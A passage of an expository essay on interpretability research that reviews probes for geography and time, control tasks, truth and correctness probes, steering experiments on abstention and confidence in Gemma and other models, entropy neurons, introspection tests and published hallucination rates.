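| United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
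| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The more flexible probe hardly improved the results, so the information is available in linear form. Results were worst for New York, probably because few of the places on that list are well known.

A probe can score well even if the model has no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark realised. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and likewise for other countries. A probe could multiply each by the country's average latitude and add up the results. It would place every French town at France's average latitude and score well, but the probe would have learned that latitude from the labels, and the model need not contain it.

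To test for this, they fitted probes without any places from one country and then used them to locate that country's places. They measured error as the share of all predicted points that lay closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place did, so chance would be 50%. Leaving out the country raised the largest model's error from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to get the missing country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model could also have features for regions that don't follow national borders.

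They also looked for signs that the model uses this information. In the smallest model, they found a neuron whose activation correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed it at various values while the model completed sentences ending "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed in all three of their examples. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh of its previous value.

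These experiments show that some neurons related to place and time affect predictions, but the Etna sentence is among the most affected of many sentences. A test as strong as the Othello edits would change a city's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about the city's neighbours, time zone and distance from other cities all changed to match.

### Rough maps in word counts

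A map could also come from a much simpler source. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counts of which words occur together can contain one. Suppose the names of two towns each occur in 1% of passages. If the names were unrelated, they would share 0.01% of passages. If they share 0.04%, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts. Methods such as word2vec, which gives every word one fixed vector, in effect compress a table of the logarithms of these ratios:

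M_ij ≈ ln( P_ij / (P_i · P_j) )

Here P_i is how often word i occurs, and P_ij is how often words i and j occur together. If the ratio depends only on the distance between the towns, one could redraw the map from the table, as one could from the mileage chart in a road atlas.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the main components of the word vectors then form waves, which rise and fall smoothly along the timeline or across the map. The longest waves give a rough position and shorter ones refine it, so a linear probe can recover the coordinates. For the months of the year, the longest waves form a circle. In vectors of moderate size, this geometry survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the time of year also affects how often each month appears with many other words. Since the statistics get their calendar or map structure from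 the world, "surface statistics" and "a model of the world" are less distinct than the usual contrast suggests.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the Llama 2 result such vectors reproduce. It used the same places, people and kind of probe, but replaced the activations with fixed vectors. One set, GloVe, has a vector for each word, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places that share a name.

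| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R², year of death | Typical error for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

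The article vectors have an advantage because each is already matched to a specific place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support this kind of decoding, not as a fair comparison with Llama. Some of the associations are easy to recognise. For example, vectors for places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those for places further west were closer to the names of American universities.

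Much of every score comes from identifying the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than either language model. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average. That is a hard test, though, because a linear probe has to extrapolate to parts of the world for which it has no examples.

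Llama 2's activations nevertheless contain some information about where places lie within their country that GloVe's word vectors don't account for, although richer word associations might. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that linearly identified the country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe's predictions of position within the country correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the part that GloVe could explain lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

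Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a case where more work is needed to show that a world model is learned and not already present in the input. Taken strictly, the input is only the tokens of a name. Barenholtz reports that a probe on the average of a name's input vectors had an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, against 0.88 for both in a later layer. The network's computation therefore lets a linear probe read a good deal of geography that it could not read from the input vectors. By this test the map is at least partly learned, even if the network built it only from word associations.

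### What control tasks can rule out

Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading information already in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

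| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer memorises random labels almost as easily as it learns real ones. Its 97.3% score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a version in which the layers that combine information from different words were untrained. A linear probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on the untrained version (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 compared with 31.4. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that training taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute the lower selectivity to the probe relying more on recognising individual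 words in the untrained version.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task doesn't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the method gave the wrong result. A probe that reached 74% on random labels looked the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated that it was the most selective. The paper questions whether random labels can be unrelated to what the representations encode.

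A control task can show that a probe didn't memorise the answers, but a baseline like Barenholtz's is needed to show how much the network's own computation contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion would be too strong for the geography probes. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in the training and test data, but Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names. No probe could predict random coordinates for a name that wasn't in its training data, so Llama's activations and GloVe's vectors would both look perfectly selective.

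### Maps built from the prompt

Researchers can test whether a model can learn a layout that isn't in its training data by inventing one. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues randomly assigned common words to points on a grid, so that "apple" might be beside "sand" and two steps from "bird". They then gave a model a sequence of words from a walk across the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. When the sequence was long enough, the model's vectors for the words took on the layout of the grid.

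However, the prompt also has its own pattern of which words appear together, because neighbours on the grid are neighbours in the text. A model that simply blended each word's vector with those of the words around it would produce a rough grid too, so it matters whether the model can use the grid.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models often can't use a representation they have learned from the prompt. They call a representation inert if it can be decoded but plays no part in the model's response. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably continued a walk on a grid when their output came directly after it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the reply, although the grid was just as clear in their activations.

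In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words related by an unstated rule, such as "two steps down", and the models had to name the partner of a new word. On a 4 × 4 grid, they got about 40% right. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75%. So they could work out the rule but had trouble applying it to a map they had built from the walk. Reasoning models from early 2026, which write out intermediate steps, also succeeded only some of the time.

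Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, then showed that whether models use such a map depends on the rest of the prompt. Before the real task, they gave the models worked examples, each with its own walk, word pairs and answer. The examples had the same layout as the real grid but put the words in different positions, so the models could not copy the answers. In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose on all five layouts tested.

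A linear probe predicted which words were neighbours about equally well with no worked examples and with 32, so the map itself did not become clearer. To measure how much the model used the map, the researchers deleted the directions the probe had found, then repeatedly trained a new probe and deleted its directions too. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than deleting the same number of random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples.

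The worked examples also changed where the map was in the activations, since probes trained on prompts with examples failed to decode the grid from prompts without them. The examples may shift the map to a part of the activations that later layers can use more easily. Some of the improvement came from shortcuts the models learned, such as ruling out some of the candidate words, rather than from using the map. Even so, the models' reliance on the map changed while the map remained equally easy to decode, and probe studies tend to conflate the two.

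### Probes for truth

A truth probe is meant to detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A probe trained on labelled statements may instead learn a feature that only correlates with truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein showed by adding sentences with "not".

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe whose outputs for the two versions, p₁ and p₂, had to be consistent and decisive. The probe minimised

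(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

This is 0 when one output is 1 and the other is 0, as it should be for a claim and its denial. But a probe can score 0 without tracking truth. Suppose half the questions end with the irrelevant word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" after "banana", and the reverse after "shed", also scores 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and found that the method could pick up the added word instead of the answer.

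Even a probe that passes such tests can't read truth directly, because a network has access only to what it has computed from text. At most, the probe can find what the network treats as true. On questions with agreed answers, this usually matches what most people say, so researchers need questions where the two differ, such as those about popular misconceptions, to tell them apart.

### Predicting success before the answer

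Whether a model has an estimate of its own chance of being right is more relevant to confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models an extra output and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". It worked well on the kind of questions used in training and carried over partly to other kinds, where it was poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint.

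This rules out a fixed rating for each question, but the predictions could still reflect general difficulty, since a hint makes a question easier for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also compared two models trained on different text. They found signs that each model's predictions reflected which questions that particular model could answer, though much of the signal was common to both. Because they trained the extra output for this purpose, the result shows that the information can be extracted, but not that an ordinary model uses it before answering.

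*No Answer Needed* (2025) instead used linear probes on activations taken after the question but before the first token of the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, but they did much less well on mathematical reasoning. This pattern fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that a model can predict its answer to a factual question but not the result of a long calculation. It would also fit if the probes detected how famous the subject of a question is, since fame would help predict success on all kinds of trivia but not on arithmetic. Comparing questions about equally famous subjects would help to distinguish the two explanations.

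A good score on a second dataset may also come from a different signal than the score on the first. Yax and colleagues found this when their models made forecasts outside the training domain.

### An estimate, an easy question or the truth

A correctness probe could be reading the model's own estimate of whether the answer is correct, how easy the question is for models and people in general, or whether the answer is true. The table shows the score each kind of probe should give to each of four answers.

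| The model's answer | Own estimate | Ease of the question | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip on an easy question, which the model doubts | Low | High | Low |
| A popular misconception that the model shares | High | Low | Low |
| An obscure fact that the model happens to know | High | Low | High |
| A lucky guess on a hard question | Low | Low | High |

Few questions in an ordinary test set are like these. On easy questions, the model is usually both right and sure of its answer, so all three kinds of probe would get similar results, and a single AUROC can't show which kind a probe is.

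Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. This doesn't work for probes that read only the question, but researchers can train two such probes on one model's activations, one to predict that model's successes and the other to predict a different model's. If both do equally well, the activations mainly reflect difficulty.

Fixed word vectors are a useful baseline here too. Barenholtz applied them to claims about emotion, using stories written under instructions never to name the emotion a character felt. Averaged word vectors still picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. If the averaged vectors of a question's words predict a model's errors as well as its activations do, a probe trained on those activations may only have learned which topics the model is bad at.

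*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control that researchers could adapt to test correctness probes. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they must detect something besides position. For correctness, researchers could shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among questions of the same topic and difficulty.

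A correctness probe also has to predict correctness better than the model's output distribution does. Neither Damani and colleagues' probe nor the activations in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* clearly did. The probes in *No Answer Needed* outperformed the models' stated confidence, but stated confidence is easy to outperform because it often varies little.

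## Changing a model's confidence from inside

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its confidence by editing its activations, as others did with the Othello board, and checking whether its behaviour changes. Abstention is a useful behaviour to study because a model that is allowed to decline a question should do so when it is unsure.

### When models choose to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment. The researchers turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options each. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

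In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the chosen option's probability, after temperature scaling, as the model's calibrated confidence. In a separate run, they showed the model its own answer and asked for a verbal confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and told the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong.

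Calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. But it left most of the variation unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit).

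Kumaran, Daw and colleagues infer from the fitted curve that GPT-4o has a threshold of about 77%, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. This number depends on what else is in the regression. The coefficients they report for confidence alone give a halfway point of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%.

### Steering Gemma towards an answer

The third phase intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. To build a steering vector, the researchers first calculated a margin for each question:

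m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

Here C₁ to C₄ are the calibrated probabilities of the four real options and C₅ is the probability of abstaining. The researchers selected 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one. They used only questions Gemma had answered correctly, so that the two groups would not differ in accuracy. The steering vector was the difference between the groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They added the vector, or its opposite, at the same position while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

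Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The effect was largest around layer 31, about halfway through the network.

Steering had much less effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% when it answered 93% of them and 59.2% when it answered only 33.5%. By these figures, about half of the answers it gave at the 93% setting but withheld at the 33.5% setting were right, so low-confidence steering made Gemma withhold many answers that were nearly as accurate as those it kept. The vector may still have something to do with confidence, because Gemma's calibrated confidence was itself a weak guide to its errors (AUROC 0.63).

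### An internal confidence or a push towards "5"?

The result shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence, because the margin used to find it includes the probability of abstaining. In the small-margin group, that probability averaged 0.27, compared with 0.12 in the large-margin group. The vector may therefore partly encode "the next token is 5". If so, adding it would make Gemma output "5" whether or not its confidence in the other options had changed.

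The changes in confidence don't rule this out. High-confidence steering raised the probability of the best real option and lowered the probability of abstaining, and the two changes were strongly correlated (r = −0.89). But the five probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the best option has a probability of 0.37, "5" (abstaining) has 0.25, and the other three options share the remaining 0.38. If an intervention raises only the logit of "5", tripling its weight before the probabilities are rescaled, "5" rises to 0.50 and the best option falls to 0.25. Gemma would seem to have lost confidence in its answer, even though that answer has 49% of the four real options' combined probability, as before.

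Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also carried out a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the routes by which it might occur. They attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to a shift of confidence between "5" and the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They measured the first route as

shift = change in max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − change in C₅

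This is the change in the margin. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. If the margin was 0.12 before steering, Gemma would abstain whenever the shift was below −0.12. Any intervention that makes Gemma abstain has to lower the margin, whatever it does inside the network, so the analysis can't distinguish a change in confidence from a direct push towards "5".

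The prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer, so "5" could mean "none of these is right" as well as "I don't know". A model could therefore choose "5" while being quite sure that all four options were wrong.

Changing the labels would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could build the vector from prompts where "5" means abstain, then test it on prompts where "2" means abstain and "5" is a real answer. A confidence vector should still change how often the model abstains, while a vector for the token "5" should make the model choose answer "5". Researchers could also build the vector from the first phase, when the model could not abstain, and compare its effects with those of random vectors of the same size. The study describes neither control.

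### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to judge silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to give it only if that probability exceeded a threshold between 0% and 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and calibrated confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions the models declined to answer.

The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model with a calibrated confidence of 80% should start to abstain when the threshold passes 80%. On the fitted curves, GPT-4o reached a 50% chance of abstaining at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen 80B at 67% and DeepSeek 671B at 76%. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at the highest threshold.

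Each model could produce much the same pattern without comparing an internal estimate with the number in the prompt. Suppose a higher threshold raises the logit of "5", while evidence for an answer raises the logit of that answer. The model would abstain whenever "5" had the highest logit, so it would abstain more at high thresholds and less on questions where the evidence strongly favored one answer. No part of the network would have to estimate how likely the answer was to be right. In that case, "GPT-4o uses its confidence to decide" would be true on the output reading but not on the internal-state reading.

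### Evidence for something more than the output

Other results in the study are stronger evidence for an internal state than the steering is. Gemma's activations in the first phase, when it could not yet abstain, predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The AUROC was 0.77 after the researchers controlled for calibrated and verbal confidence, and fell only to 0.75 when they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options and their spread. A vector for "5, meaning abstain" can't explain this, because "5" did not have that meaning in the first phase.

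Competition between tokens might still explain some of it, since the probabilities of the four options don't reflect how strongly the model favours those options over other tokens. Logits of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give the same four probabilities as logits of 6, 4, 4 and 4. If "5" has a logit of 4, that is the highest logit in the first case but not in the second. Controlling for the model's full set of logits would test this.

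Verbal confidence provides separate evidence, because in all four models it helped to predict abstention even when the regression already included calibrated confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and verbal confidence came from a different run with different possible outputs, so competition between "5" and the other digits doesn't explain its contribution. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence, including 27 percentage points that calibrated confidence could not account for.

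A shared cause is therefore plausible, but it may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. Verbal confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, yet it predicted abstention about as well as calibrated confidence did. The researchers also trained a probe to predict whether Gemma's answers were correct. The information it detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention at about chance (AUROC 0.51). The shared cause might be caution about certain kinds of question. The regressions controlled for topic and wording, but only through ten numbers per question, which kept 23% of the variation in a fuller numerical description.

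### Neurons that flatten the output

Some neurons have a clearer effect on confidence in the output sense. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer. Their large output weights suggest that they matter, but they hardly favour any token over another.

Entropy neurons work through normalisation, which rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before the final matrix converts it into logits. A few directions in this vector, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, have almost no direct effect on the logits. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely along these directions. This makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks all of it, including the part that determines the logits.

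For example, suppose the useful part of the vector has length 3 and produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia". If a neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Normalisation then shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size, and the logits become 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5/3 would change the logits in the same way. The probability of "David" falls from 0.67 to 0.54, but it is still the most likely token.

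To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the prediction loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect on loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which are a reasonable guess when a model has little other information.

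Both kinds of neuron are real internal parts that regulate how confident the output is, but they don't have to represent confidence, just as a valve can control the flow of water without measuring it. In one case study, entropy neurons flattened the output when the model was continuing a passage that had appeared earlier in the text. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a hedge against the large losses from confident wrong predictions. The hedge could depend on an estimate of reliability or just on the repetition, and researchers would have to trace what activates the neurons to find out which. The effect is visible in the spread of the output distribution, so it is not emergent in Li and colleagues' sense.

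### Familiar names

A different mechanism helps determine whether a chatbot tries to answer at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a few active features. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. They had trained the autoencoders on a base model, yet the same directions affected how often the chat version refused to answer. The researchers suggest that the later training reused a mechanism the base model already had. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to where the model produces its answer.

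In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers intervened to make the model treat the made-up name Michael Batkin as familiar, it claimed that he played chess.

Of the mechanisms discussed here, this is the closest to a signal of ignorance as opposed to chance. An unfamiliar name indicates that the model lacks information, whereas a fair coin is familiar but still unpredictable. However, a model may recognise a famous film without knowing who edited it, and a familiarity signal would then make it more likely to answer when it should decline. "The model doesn't recognise this name" is therefore a better description of the state than "the model is unsure of its answer".

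### How a model produces a stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, examines when a model computes its stated confidence. The model might compute it only when asked, using the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. The prompts contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the request for a confidence level, which ended in a colon. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because each token in a transformer can draw only on earlier tokens.

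The experiments on Gemma 3 27B favour the second explanation. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed it, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into a run with high stated confidence, and the stated confidence fell. Copying from high to low raised it. To control for the general disruption of importing another question's activations, they also made swaps between questions with similar confidence. The shifts were much larger than this disruption could explain.

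The researchers also blocked attention between tokens to trace where the information goes. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the stated figure in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control. Blocking its attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With a longer prompt, blocking its attention to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information can also travel through the many tokens in between. The line break is therefore one important place where Gemma stores its evaluation, but probably not the only one.

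This design is less open to the objection about pushing a particular token, because the activations at the line break were computed before the model processed the list of possible confidence levels. They are therefore unlikely to encode the words "Almost certain". The pattern also held when the model gave its confidence as a number, and in a smaller Qwen model. Most of the results held in Magistral, a model that reasons before it answers.

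The stored state also contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break in one layer explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, which helps produce the answer, did not change stated confidence. These results are good evidence for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it.

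The separate evaluation behind Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. The two studies also give some reason to doubt that the model has a single internal confidence. Steering just before the answer changed whether Gemma abstained in one study, but steering at the corresponding position in the other had no effect on the confidence it later stated. The studies used different tasks and vectors, so this comparison is only rough. Adding the vector from the line break to a run in which the model can withdraw its answer would test more directly whether one state controls both abstention and stated confidence.

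### Can models report their own states?

A stated confidence that depends on a stored evaluation is a modest form of self-report. Experiments on introspection test whether models can report other internal states too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Jack Lindsey told models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on others he added nothing. He then asked whether the model noticed anything.

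With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept on only about 20% of trials, and some other models did so less often. In the successful cases, it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection by noticing that its own text kept returning to one subject. But Lindsey warns that the model may have been embellishing when it called the injected thought "overly intense".

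Control trials, which contain no injection, are essential because a large disturbance might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection. A model that always said "yes" would be right half the time, so its correct detections have to be compared with its false alarms on the control trials. Naming the concept doesn't show that the model detected a change, because adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. The study therefore uses a second model to judge separately whether an answer reports an injection and whether it names the right concept.

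Success in these tests shows that an internal change can influence a model's report about its internal states, but not that the model can report its ordinary confidence accurately. An injected concept is an unusual disturbance that is easy to name, while a confidence estimate has to reflect how likely the model's answer is to match the facts. The swaps at the line break are more relevant to confidence because they used states that arose naturally as the model answered questions.

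### Confidence and willingness to guess

A model's behaviour depends on its policy as well as its confidence. Two people equally unsure of an answer may behave differently if one dislikes silence and the other dislikes being wrong. The second phase of the abstention study shows how much policies can differ between models given the same questions and instructions. The guess rate in the table is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

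| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could abstain | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 5% |

Gemma's guess rate was about ten times DeepSeek's, although their calibrated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68. DeepSeek kept its rate low by declining most of the questions it could have answered, including some it would have got right by luck. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

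Current models differ just as widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reported a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

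These rates don't measure how much the models know. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on most of the rest. Huxiu notes that Carbon guessed more often than Argon but scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

The rates don't rank the models' internal confidence either. GPT-6.2 Astra might have no signal that distinguishes its guesses from its knowledge, or it might have a good one and answer anyway. Instructing the model to answer only above a confidence threshold, such as 90%, could help to separate these cases. If the instruction removed most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones, the model must have had a usable signal that its normal policy did not use. If it removed the same proportion of each, it would have made the model more reluctant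 to answer but no better at choosing what to answer.
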